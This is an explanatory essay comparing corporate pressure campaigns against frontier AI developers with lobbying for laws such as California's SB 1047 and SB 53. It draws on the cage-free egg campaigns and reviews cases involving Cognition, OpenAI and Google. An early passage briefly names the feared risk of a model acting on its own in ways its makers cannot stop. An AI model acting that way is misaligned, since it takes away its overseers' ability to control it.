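# Targeting AI Companies Directly versus Lobbying Governments to Regulate Them

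## The two routes and four ways to compare them

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A handful of private companies, called frontier developers, train them, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Newcomers are rare because entry is so expensive. The office of Scott Wiener, a California state senator who has written two bills on the subject, said that training the most advanced models costs hundreds of millions of dollars (statement reprinted in California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 53*, 2025).

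Each developer decides which dangerous abilities to test a model for and when the model is safe enough to release. People outside the companies who want more caution can press a company to change its conduct, or press a government to make all the companies change theirs. These advocates worry most about the dangers in Wiener's bills: a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or a model that acts on its own in ways its makers cannot stop.

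### Pressing a company, pressing a legislature

A company campaign is an organised effort by outsiders to make a named company adopt a specific practice, using publicity, customers, staff or investors. The method comes to AI largely from animal welfare. Jamie Harris, in *Corporate campaigns work* (2023), urged AI safety groups to copy it, citing a funder's estimate that animal advocates had won about 3,000 new corporate policies in ten years. Harris said the method needs a nonprofit with permanent staff that keeps pressure on particular companies. The staff can begin with friendly meetings, but if those fail, they must be willing to hurt the company's press coverage and take up some of its time.

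In June 2024 a new nonprofit, the Midas Project, tried this on Cognition, a startup that makes Devin, an AI agent that writes and runs code on its own. The group asked Cognition to publish a safety policy based on evaluations, which are tests of what harm a system could do, and gathered support through a petition and social media. The Midas Project later reported that Cognition had released an acceptable use policy, which sets rules for customers and was not what the campaign had asked for.

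A campaign's ask is the specific change it demands, and outsiders must be able to tell whether the company has made that change. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, had worked on campaigns against food companies before he turned to AI. In a reply to Harris, he observed that food companies readily say they are committed to animal welfare but are much more reluctant to name a certified cage-free standard, which opens them to liability. He feared that AI companies would mostly make vague promises, because in 2023 nobody had settled what an audit of an AI model should contain or who should carry it out.

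A legislative campaign is an organised effort to pass, strengthen or defend a law. Campaigners set out their demands in the text of a bill and try to persuade legislators and whoever signs it. California's SB 1047 is the best-known example for frontier AI. Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) on the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Its sponsors were the advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade associations opposed it.

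The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047* (2024), described the bill as it stood that June, before its final amendments. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build in the means to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or comparable harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. From 2028, an accredited outside auditor would have had to certify compliance. The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

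### Voluntary commitments and safety frameworks

Much of what advocates ask for, on either route, starts from voluntary commitments that the companies have already made. These are public promises that no law obliges a company to make or keep. Governments have reasons to accept them. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, companies can try different ways of reaching the same goal and use one approach across countries with different laws. But the promises carry no penalties and often nobody monitors them, so a company can claim to take part and change nothing.

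The most important voluntary commitment here is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they trigger. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In a framework, the company names the threats it takes seriously, such as help with hacking or with biological weapons, and describes how capable a model would have to be to make each threat real. It commits to testing at certain points, typically during training, before deployment and after it. If a model reaches that level of capability, the company applies the stronger security or the restrictions on use that it set out beforehand.

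Sixteen companies promised such frameworks at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs, according to the first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Twelve companies published frameworks in 2025, according to *Second key update* (2025), the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of an international scientific report. The frameworks vary a good deal. METR notes that Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use, and that xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the large developers had published fuller frameworks by June 2026, but that some still lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute campaigns for AI regulation,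 so it probably grades strictly, but anyone can check the documents for these gaps.

A legislature can also write an existing company practice into law, which is called codification. California did so in 2025 with SB 53, Wiener's second bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed at frontier AI safety. The full duties apply to developers that pass the 10^26 threshold and earn over $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework and comply with it, and a violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The advocates behind SB 53 argued that developers were managing grave risks themselves with no duty to tell the public how. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses reported that they also called the bill's demands minimal compared with what the companies were already doing voluntarily.

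### The market-failure argument

Johnston made a single argument for both routes when he launched his group in *Announcing The Midas Project* (2024). He called AI risk at least partly a market failure, meaning that ordinary buying and selling leaves society worse off than it could be. He argued that developers are in a race, so even those who worry most about safety have to move fast and cut corners. Consumers broadly agree that the risks are serious and would like the industry to slow down, but that opinion has little to do with their daily experience of AI products. There is also no obvious common standard that they could reward by choosing the products that meet it.

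When neither sellers nor buyers can correct a problem, the usual remedy is regulation. A rule that applies to every AI developer keeps any of them from gaining an advantage by being careless. Johnston called regulation the most promising solution for AI safety, but he turned to companies because regulation was coming too slowly and the field was so young that nobody knew which safeguards would prove most useful. He hoped publicity could get companies to compete on safety, much as animal advocates had connected people's existing dislike of battery cages to the eggs at a particular restaurant chain.

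If competition makes companies cut corners, a campaign against one of them leaves the competition in place, and that company has good reason to concede only what it can easily give up. Johnston had raised this problem a year earlier, writing under Harris's essay that a food company can work out what cage-free eggs will cost, whereas the losses from falling behind in AI might have no upper limit. His argument makes company campaigns look like a stopgap, useful only if it holds until regulation arrives. By July 2026, it was in doubt whether it would hold. The Future of Life Institute reported that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments, and Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), took the report to suggest that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

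Supporters of legislation add that the companies cannot be trusted to police themselves. In a June 2024 open letter, current and former employees of frontier AI companies wrote that their employers had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that corporate governance structures would not be enough to change this. A law can also provide things that a campaign would struggle to win, such as the legal protection that SB 1047 and SB 53 both included for employees who report dangers to the authorities.

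The case against starting with legislation is mostly about timing, because a statute written too early may require the wrong tests. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he accepted that the problem was urgent but wanted rules that rested on empirical evidence and could change with the technology. Supporters of the bill argued that its risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. A law that requires existing practice changes little at first, but it makes the practice harder to abandon and extends it to companies that never adopted it.

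### Speed, durability, reach and vulnerability to reversal

A law that changes little at first can be better or worse than a promise that changes more, depending on what one measures. Four measures cover most of what advocates disagree about.

Speed is the time from the first demand to changed conduct. It is measured from the date advocates publicly make a precise demand, or a legislator introduces the bill, to the date the company runs the tests or publishes the document. A press release or a governor's signature does not count as the end point, because either can come long before anyone acts. SB 1047 was introduced in February 2024 and vetoed without changing any company's conduct. SB 53 is harder to time, because treating it as a second attempt at the same demand rather than a new one adds about a year. A law's speed is therefore hard to interpret without its starting date.

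Durability is how long the change lasts if nobody attacks it. Some changes lapse through neglect, as when the staff who ran the tests leave or a new product falls outside the wording of the promise. Statutes can also become outdated, since a threshold in arithmetic operations may no longer identify the dangerous models once training methods change. Wiener's bills allowed for this. SB 1047 would have let a new state body redefine the covered models from 2027, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year. Other commitments have a built-in end, such as the promises companies made to the White House in 2023, which they said they would follow until regulation on the same issues came into force.

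Reach is the share of frontier developers that a law or promise binds. A law binds every developer that has a legal duty under it, while a promise binds only the company that made it, and only in the weak sense that outsiders can point to the text. Reach also depends on which companies count as frontier developers. The signatories at Seoul included Samsung and IBM, which are not competing to build the most capable models. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories with no published framework, including Mistral, Minimax and Zhipu, which train large general-purpose models of their own. A count of signatures would not show either fact. Cognition was not a frontier developer, so even a complete victory there would have added nothing to reach.

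Vulnerability to reversal covers who can undo a change and how easily. A company can undo its own promise by rewriting its framework whenever its leaders choose. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them since February 2026. Revisions don't necessarily weaken a framework, and one for a technology that moves this fast probably has to change often. But a company can weaken its framework without any outsider's consent. To undo a state law, an opponent needs a majority in the legislature, a favourable court, or a federal law that overrides it.

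One might conclude that anything official is safer than a promise, and this is wrong. President Biden's executive order on AI placed mandatory requirements on companies, and his successor rescinded it. Nobody undid the voluntary commitments that the same administration had obtained, as Wang and colleagues note. (Perhaps nobody needed to, given how little the promises constrained anyone.)

### Cases that fit neither route

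Some efforts mix the two routes. The White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024 were promises that companies made to governments. They count as voluntary commitments here because no law compelled them, although officials asked for them. The White House promises spread quickly, with seven companies signing in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple the following year. They were also loosely worded. Wang and colleagues had to break eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators to score the companies, which averaged 53 percent. The scores are based on what companies had disclosed, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would score the same as one that broke it.

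Ballot measures let voters pass a law directly, in states that allow it. Advocates avoid the legislature and the governor's veto, but they have to gather signatures and pay for a statewide campaign. Animal advocates have used ballot measures alongside their company campaigns. In 2018 California voters passed Proposition 12, which bans the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in less space than the law requires. Such laws are unusually hard to reverse in California because the legislature generally cannot amend them without voter approval.

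State attorneys general can act under existing laws. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its plan to convert to a more conventional company involved the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Johnston urged people to write to both, reasoning that officials who almost never receive letters from the public might notice them. He did not expect them to block the conversion, but he thought close scrutiny could significantly change its terms. Such a campaign puts pressure on public officials but changes only one company's conduct, so its reach is similar to that of a company campaign.

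Advocates can also appeal directly to a president. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that in 2026 the group Humans First published a letter in which more than 60 Donald Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, asked him to examine and approve the most powerful new models before release. Such an order could cover every American developer at once, but the next president could quickly withdraw it.

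## How pressure moves a company

Outside campaigners cannot order a company to act, so they have to make refusing worse for it than agreeing. David Baron, a Stanford economist, introduced the term private politics for this kind of contest, which the two sides settle without the government. Activists often turn to it after losing in a legislature. After the Senate declined to raise fuel economy standards, for example, the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, announced that it was taking its case to car buyers (Baron and Diermeier, *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, 2005).

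### The steps of a campaign

Campaigners usually pick one company, even when they want to change a whole industry. Drivers can easily avoid one brand of petrol, but few can give up petrol, and rival companies may change their own conduct to avoid being targeted next. The Rainforest Action Network, an American environmental group, wanted carmakers to act on climate change and chose Ford over General Motors, although General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. Ford had one prominent brand, its chairman had supported environmental causes, and other groups were already campaigning against it.

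Johnston wrote in the comments under the Midas Project's launch post that he chose Cognition because it made a risky product, lagged behind on safety and was too small to ignore a campaign. One reader objected that the larger dangers lay with the companies training the models Cognition built on. Johnston largely agreed, but he thought that winning a campaign against a larger company takes more resources. He wanted to gain supporters and a reputation first, as animal advocates had done by getting local restaurants to drop foie gras before they took on McDonald's.

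The campaigners then choose a demand and present it to the company privately. Johnston's group asked Cognition for an "industry-standard" policy, which was hard to call unreasonable because nearly all the leading AI companies already had one. Cognition did not answer the group's emails, but other companies settle at this stage. Lowe's, a chain of home improvement shops, agreed to the Rainforest Action Network's demands on timber from old-growth forests before the group had run any advertisements.

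If the company refuses or doesn't reply, the group makes its threat public. Baron and Diermeier describe the threat as a take-it-or-leave-it offer that promises a reward if the company meets the demand and harm if it doesn't. The company has to believe both promises. The Rainforest Action Network expected each campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year, and it planned to run no more than three at once. It kept up a campaign against two Mitsubishi companies for eight years, even though it was clear early on that they were unlikely to change much. That persistence probably made its later threats easier to believe.

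Campaigners can escalate by turning to the companies that the target depends on. Few members of the public dealt with the timber company Boise Cascade, so the Rainforest Action Network went to its customers. The copying chain Kinko's quickly agreed to stop buying old-growth products, and the retailers Home Depot and then Lowe's did the same. Boise Cascade now faced losing part of its market, and it agreed to stop logging in old-growth forests.

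After a company concedes, the group ends its campaign and moves on to another, often with greater demands. The company that conceded may want its rivals to follow. When Citigroup accepted the Rainforest Action Network's demands on lending, its chief executive offered to call Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase and urge them to do the same.

Many companies concede by promising to change by a certain date, so somebody has to check whether they did. The Open Wing Alliance (2026), a coalition of 84 animal protection groups, checks on companies that have promised to stop using eggs from caged hens. In January 2026 it named nine restaurant businesses, including Krispy Kreme and Shake Shack, that had not reported meeting their own 2025 deadlines.

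### When a company concedes

A company that cares only about money concedes when the damage it expects from a continuing campaign exceeds the cost of conceding:

monthly damage × expected remaining months > cost of conceding

Suppose, with invented numbers, that campaigners want a developer to let outside testers examine each new model before release. Conceding would cost the developer $1 million for testing and $3 million in sales lost to a month's delay, or $4 million in total. The campaign costs it $500,000 a month in lost contracts, management time and higher pay for nervous recruits. If the executives expect the campaign to last another 12 months, refusing will cost $6 million and they should concede. If they think the group will run out of money in five months, refusing will cost only $2.5 million and they should wait.

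The break-even point is eight months. Damage already suffered doesn't count, so a company that has endured a long campaign may still hold out if it expects the campaign to end soon. The group can lower the break-even point by asking for less. If it asked only for a published testing policy that cost the company $1 million, the break-even point would fall to two months.

How long the company expects the group to last therefore matters as much as the damage the group does each month. Most groups have little track record for the company to judge by. *NGO Activism* (Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith, 2024) covers 2,512 campaigns by 731 groups against companies listed on American stock exchanges, and more than half of the groups had launched only one.

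Baron and Diermeier state the rule more generally. The company concedes if

π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x_0) − h

where π(x_0) is its profit under current practices, π(x_D) its lower profit if it meets the demand, r the value of the reward, and h the harm from the campaign. The reward might be public praise, a seal of approval or a promise to leave the company alone. Groups mostly rely on harm because rewards are expensive to provide. A seal requires continuous checks, and customers may take no notice of it.

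The group doesn't know whether the company responds to incentives or refuses on principle. The more likely the company is to respond, the more the group demands and the more harm it threatens, because it will probably never have to carry out the threat. If AI campaigners follow the same logic, they will put more pressure on the developer that talks most about safety than on one that openly dismisses it.

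### Heading off a campaign

A company can anticipate pressure and take a voluntary step to head off a campaign or reduce the demand for a law, which is called forestalling. Baron and Diermeier calculate how large the step has to be in a simple case, where each further improvement is worth the same to the activist group and each additional unit of harm or praise costs the group more to deliver than the last. The cost of campaigning then equals half of the group's expected gain. If the group thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the company will give in, the company can remove the reason for a campaign by making 30 percent of the change the group would have demanded.

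A company gains from acting early only if activists then leave it alone, rather than treating the voluntary step as a new starting point and campaigning for the rest of their demands. Baron and Diermeier conclude that a group benefits from a reputation for sparing companies that take substantial steps. But one group cannot promise that others will also spare them.

In the later model of *Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics* (Baron, 2014), activists moderate their demands to get more voluntary change before a campaign. This may be because the company would probably grant a modest demand, which makes the threat of a campaign for it more believable. Moderation can also lead the company to accept a campaign rather than prevent it. Groups may also divide the work. *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron, 2012) considers a confrontational group alongside a cooperative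 one that offers companies expertise and legitimacy. The greater the threat from the confrontational group, the harder companies compete to work with the cooperative one.

The evidence for forestalling is suggestive. Baron and Diermeier cite a study of American factories by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, who found that companies cut toxic emissions below the legal limits, and cut them further in states with more environmentalists. Those states may also differ in other ways, such as being more likely to pass a stricter law. If forestalling is common, a list of campaign victories will understate what campaigners achieve, because it will leave out changes that companies made to avoid a campaign.

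### Where the leverage comes from

Campaigners can harm a company through several groups it depends on. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from other industries, so applying it to AI developers involves some guesswork.

Fioretti and colleagues found that a company's sales fell by about 5 percent after campaigns launched against it on the day of its annual shareholder meeting, when press attention peaks. Campaigns launched on other days had no detectable effect on sales. The 5 percent figure may overstate the effect, since the gap between the two groups of companies began to open in the quarter before the campaigns. People can switch chatbots more easily than banks, which helps campaigners, but Johnston noted that users have no obvious common standard for picking a safer one.

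Large business customers may matter more. In the comments on the Midas Project's launch post, one reader doubted that a campaign could move Cognition, because its coding agent seemed to be a product for businesses and, as the reader understood it, animal advocates had succeeded only with companies that sell to the public. Johnston replied that animal groups had done best with foodservice providers, which run canteens for institutions. These companies have few customers, each of them valuable, so losing a multimillion-dollar contract with a hospital or university to a competitor with better standards is a serious threat.

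The reader thought this made the hospital the real target, and hospitals do deal with the public. Johnston answered that the target is whichever institution can end the campaign by meeting the demand, here the foodservice company. He accepted that hospitals and universities care partly because their patients and students do, so their suppliers are one step removed from public opinion. He added that Chicken Watch, a public database of animal welfare pledges, listed 586 commitments from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors, and that some of these companies clearly sell to other businesses. The reader conceded the point.

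Johnston was right that campaigns can move companies that sell to businesses, but the customers in his examples could switch suppliers. A university, for example, can hire a caterer that already buys cage-free eggs. If no frontier developer offers the safeguard that campaigners want, business customers cannot get it by switching. Campaigners probably have the best chance when they ask for something those customers already want, such as an independent security audit or prompt notice of failures.

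The same reader suspected that AI companies worry much more than food companies about losing employees to competitors, and advised campaigners to appeal to staff without singling out individuals. Few people can train a frontier model, and rivals are eager to hire them. Some employees also share the campaigners' concerns, as the open letter of June 2024 showed. But employees who own shares lose money if their company's growth slows, and the most worried may resign, after which the company no longer has to listen to them.

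Press coverage brings a campaign to the attention of all the other groups. Fioretti and colleagues found that a campaign in the week of the annual meeting doubled the chance of bad coverage on environmental or social issues, compared with a campaign four months earlier. But companies' ratings on those issues improved afterwards only if the campaign began three to six months before the meeting, and only by 2 to 3 percent. Publicity on the day of the meeting produced no measurable improvement. For AI campaigners, this suggests that press coverage helps most while the company can still change a decision, for instance before it has set a release date.

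Investors matter to frontier developers because training is so expensive. A campaign can raise a developer's cost of capital by creating uncertainty. It can also pressure financiers directly, as the Rainforest Action Network did with banks that funded damaging projects. However, many investors back AI companies because they expect rapid growth, so they are more likely to respond to the risk of a lawsuit or a new law than to a complaint that the company is moving too fast.

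Fear of regulators gives campaigners leverage even when no bill is close to passing, because bad publicity attracts politicians. In Baron's 2014 model, a company facing a legislature improves its conduct just enough that the legislators can no longer agree on anything stricter. If activists make the issue matter more to the voters of the legislators whose votes decide the outcome, lobbying those legislators costs the company more, so it lobbies less and improves its conduct more. AI developers can reasonably expect new laws, so the threat of regulation is probably one of the stronger ways to influence them. However, a company that improves just enough to avoid a law may leave the public worse off than the law would have.

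Protest works mostly through the press, which is why the Rainforest Action Network staged up to 100 demonstrations against one company on a single day. Activists can use shareholder votes only at listed companies. Fioretti and colleagues found that a campaign against such a company one month before its annual meeting raised a related proposal's chance of success by about 3 percentage points.

### The cage-free precedent

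Campaigners cite the cage-free egg campaigns more than any other precedent. Animal groups asked restaurants, grocers and food manufacturers to stop buying eggs from hens kept in cages. The request concerned a single practice, and cage-free eggs were already on sale. The groups had approached companies since the 1990s, but most of the pledges came from 2015 onwards, according to *Tactics In Practice*, a review by Faunalytics, a research organisation that serves animal advocates.

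The groups have won pledges from more than 2,750 companies, according to *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025), and in January 2026 the Open Wing Alliance claimed over 3,000 commitments. Faunalytics describes evidence that the campaigns caused many of them. Founders Pledge, a charity adviser, found in 2018 that many large companies announced their pledges right after a campaign against them, that some did so in joint press releases with the campaigners, and that new pledges dried up when the groups paused their campaigns. This evidence comes from case studies, and nobody has compiled a full record of which companies the groups approached, when and how.

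The effect on hens is harder to isolate. The share of American laying hens living outside cages rose from 6 percent in 2015 to 46 percent in the figures Faunalytics cites, but ten states also banned cages or restricted the sale of caged eggs. A study of 44 countries over 13 years controlled for such laws and still found that each new corporate commitment was associated with a 0.035 percentage point increase in the share of hens kept cage-free.

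Companies have kept their older cage-free pledges far more often than those due in 2025. Sarfas, citing the Open Wing Alliance's annual count, reports that by July 2025 companies had fulfilled 92 percent of the pledges due in 2024 or earlier. Over 1,000 more pledges, about 40 percent of the total, fell due in 2025. In February 2026, Chicken Watch's data showed that companies had fulfilled only 64 percent of all pledges due by the end of 2025. Since that figure includes the older pledges, the rate for those due in 2025 alone must be lower. Advocacy groups compile these figures from company reports, suppliers and sometimes audits. They count a small chain's pledge the same as a multinational's, so the rates don't measure how many hens left their cages.

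Some companies kept their pledges where customers were paying attention and dropped them elsewhere. Unilever reports that all its eggs in Europe and North America are cage-free, compared with 7 percent in Asia and Oceania in 2023, the latest figure. It has said it will end its global commitment, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from campaigners. Kraft Heinz now commits only to Europe and North America, and Sodexo has extended its timeline to as late as 2035 in some countries. In the United States, Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods missed their 2025 deadlines and removed their policies, according to *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) by The Humane League, which founded the Open Wing Alliance. Foodservice companies, Johnston's best example, have a mixed record too. The Humane League (2026) found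 in May that some, such as Sage Dining Services, had kept their pledges, while others, such as AVI Foodsystems, had stepped back from theirs by not reporting progress.

### How well the comparison holds

A pledge to buy only cage-free eggs costs a company little. American producers put the extra cost of cage-free housing at 8 to 19 percent or more, but eggs are a small part of what a restaurant chain buys, and producers can recover the cost through higher prices. Companies can also take years to fulfill their pledges. Leading American restaurants and convenience stores took 6.57 years on average, according to Faunalytics. If an AI developer promised to start testing for dangerous abilities in six years, the promise would achieve little, because several generations of models would come out before then.

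An AI developer that slows down risks the open-ended losses Johnston warned of, and those losses grow if its rivals have made no similar promise. In the invented example, suppose a close race raises the cost of a month's delay from $3 million to $15 million. Agreeing to outside testing would then cost the company $16 million, and it would refuse unless the campaign could do that much damage.

The race also makes the campaign more damaging. When developers are close together, a lost contract strengthens a competitor, a researcher who resigns may take valuable knowledge to a rival, and executives have less time for a public quarrel. Suppose the monthly damage therefore doubles to $1 million. A 12-month campaign then costs the company $12 million, which is still less than the $16 million cost of testing, so the company refuses the testing. But the published policy still costs $1 million, so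 the company would now concede it to avoid one month of campaigning instead of two.

A race therefore makes it easier to win demands that take a company little time to meet, such as publishing a framework, protecting employees who report dangers or disclosing test results. Demands that delay a release, such as waiting until outsiders have finished testing, become harder to win if the race raises the harm from delay more than the damage that pressure can do. A developer far enough ahead that a month's delay matters little may still agree to wait, although it then has less to fear from a lost contract or a departing researcher.

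Animal advocates ran into a similar limit with a more expensive demand. The Better Chicken Commitment sets five requirements for chickens raised for meat, including more space, humane slaughter and slower-growing breeds. By February 2026 companies had fulfilled only 6 percent of the commitments due by 2025, and 76 percent of the companies with those deadlines had published no progress. The campaign is newer than the cage-free one, which partly explains the gap. But British companies have made progress on space and living conditions while resisting the change of breed, which costs the most.

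## What campaigns against AI companies have won, and how fast

If AI developers behave like food companies, they will quickly grant demands that are easy to meet and resist those that would delay a release. Few cases from 2024 to 2026 have clear enough dates to test this. In some of them, the pressure came from a journalist, former employees or an accident rather than an organised campaign. Those cases matter too, because advocates often share the credit for them.

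The table starts the clock at the first public event with a known date and stops it when the company first changed something.

| Case | Clock starts | First change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | 17 May 2024: news report | 23 May 2024: OpenAI releases most former staff | 6 days |
| Cognition's safety policy | 13 June 2024: campaign launch | 4 September 2024: Cognition publishes rules for customers | 83 days |
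| OpenAI's restructuring | December 2024: OpenAI announces its plan | May 2025: OpenAI agrees to leave its nonprofit in control | About 4 months |
| Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 April 2025: Google answers a press inquiry | 16 April 2025: Google publishes a short report | 14 days |
| Google's outside testers | 9 April 2025: Fortune reports that Google won't say whether governments tested the model | 29 August 2025: Google names several testers | 142 days |

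### Cognition's policy

Johnston announced the campaign against Cognition on 13 June 2024. Besides signing the petition, volunteers emailed and called people who might influence the company. He told a reader that the Midas Project did not plan to let up until it had won.

The changelog of Cognition's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) dates its publication to 4 September, 83 days after the campaign launched. It was not the testing policy the campaign wanted, and Cognition can change it at any time. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, lists no safety evaluations by Cognition and no published red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make a system misbehave. The entry cites an early benchmark score for Cognition's Devin, so the entry may predate the policy.

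Cognition might have had commercial reasons to publish its use policy when it did, even without a campaign. On 5 September, one day after the policy appeared, it announced a new version of Devin with better support for the security requirements of large businesses, which often expect suppliers to have a use policy.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the terms, could lose vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. For many people those shares were probably worth millions of dollars. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the agreement's central passage the same day.

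The timing made the story worse for OpenAI because Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder, and Jan Leike, who had led its long-term safety team with him, had both left that Tuesday (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). On Saturday, Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have (post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). The following Wednesday, Vox obtained company documents that, according to Gizmodo, suggested he had known.

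OpenAI gave way the next day, 23 May. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from their promise not to criticise it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also said it would remove the non-disparagement language from its exit paperwork, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised.

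OpenAI kept the terms in force where the company had also agreed not to criticise the employee. Outsiders could not easily learn how many people this covered, because anyone still under the agreement might not be free to say so. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, that OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements broke federal whistleblower law. The regulator is not known to have taken any public action, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI. But Anthropic also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements and promised not to enforce the old ones against employees who raised safety concerns. A single story about OpenAI therefore changed the practice of two frontier developers, though no law required either to act.

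### Google's late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and advertised it as better than its rivals on standard tests, but did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model and the model's limits. Google had by then promised such disclosure three times: at the White House in July 2023, under a G7 code of conduct that October, and in Seoul in May 2024. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that the White House promise almost certainly covered the new model. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, added that without a card nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had run any safety evaluations.

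Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, who runs the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that the model card would come when the model went into production. But TIME pointed out that days earlier Google had made the model available to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people.

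The first card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), is dated 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called its safety information "meager". Google told Fortune that suggestions it had broken its commitments were inaccurate. On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document, which reported significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the latest update to 27 June, around the time a longer report appeared.

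The critics may have hurried Google along, but its April card had already promised a detailed technical report once the Gemini 2.5 models became generally available. OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish a safety report on Deep Research, a tool it released that February. Perhaps a large developer needs about three weeks to finish a safety report when it releases the product first.

PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, took up the issue that summer. Its director, Joseph Miller, said the group picked Google because DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is headquartered in London. Volunteers emailed their members of parliament, and on 29 August the group published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to DeepMind's chief executive. The page lists 63 signatories from Westminster and the parliaments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

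They asked Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, to set a timetable for publishing safety reports on all future models, and to state for each model which government agencies and outside groups had tested it and when. The first request would have removed the excuse that a release was only experimental.

Google replied through the press the same day. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who said that Google was keeping its Seoul promises and that the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, was among those who had checked Gemini 2.5. Google also told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis were among its other testers. It then disclosed that the institute had received the model only after its release.

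In those replies Google answered the third request, but only for one model, and offered neither a definition of deployment nor a timetable. Its practice may have been improving before the letter, though. It released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August and, according to its own list, published the model's card the same day. Other companies were doing worse. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one, and xAI had published nothing on Grok 4, released in July.

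### OpenAI's restructuring

Critics of OpenAI's restructuring could appeal to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities such as OpenAI's nonprofit parent. In December 2024 the company proposed that a for-profit corporation run the business and that the nonprofit no longer control it. The attorneys general could go to court if they thought the plan misused charitable assets.

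Opponents also went to court. Elon Musk was already suing OpenAI, claiming that it had betrayed the nonprofit mission he helped establish. Fortune (2025) reported that twelve former employees filed a brief in the case on 11 April 2025. One of them, Todor Markov, who by then worked for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, accused Altman in a declaration of lying to employees about his part in the company's practices. OpenAI had countersued Musk that same week, accusing him of bad-faith tactics meant to slow its business.

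In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general.

The pressure continued in June, when two watchdog groups, including the Midas Project, published "The OpenAI Files". Nolan (2025) described it as a collection of legal documents, press coverage and insider accounts calling for reform of the company's leadership and governance. On 5 September the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board about the deaths of young people who had used its chatbot. According to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025), they told the board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this.

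OpenAI completed the restructuring that October, about ten months after proposing it. Neither attorney general objected, and in return OpenAI accepted conditions on safety and governance, including that a committee of the nonprofit keep its existing power to stop the release of a model. OpenAI also removed the cap on investors' returns, as it had wanted from the start. Critics who wanted to block the conversion failed, but those who wanted the nonprofit to stay in charge succeeded, at least formally.

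Campaigning against OpenAI also had a cost. Johnston said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that OpenAI had served his group with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. A small nonprofit has to spend money and staff time answering one, whatever its merits.
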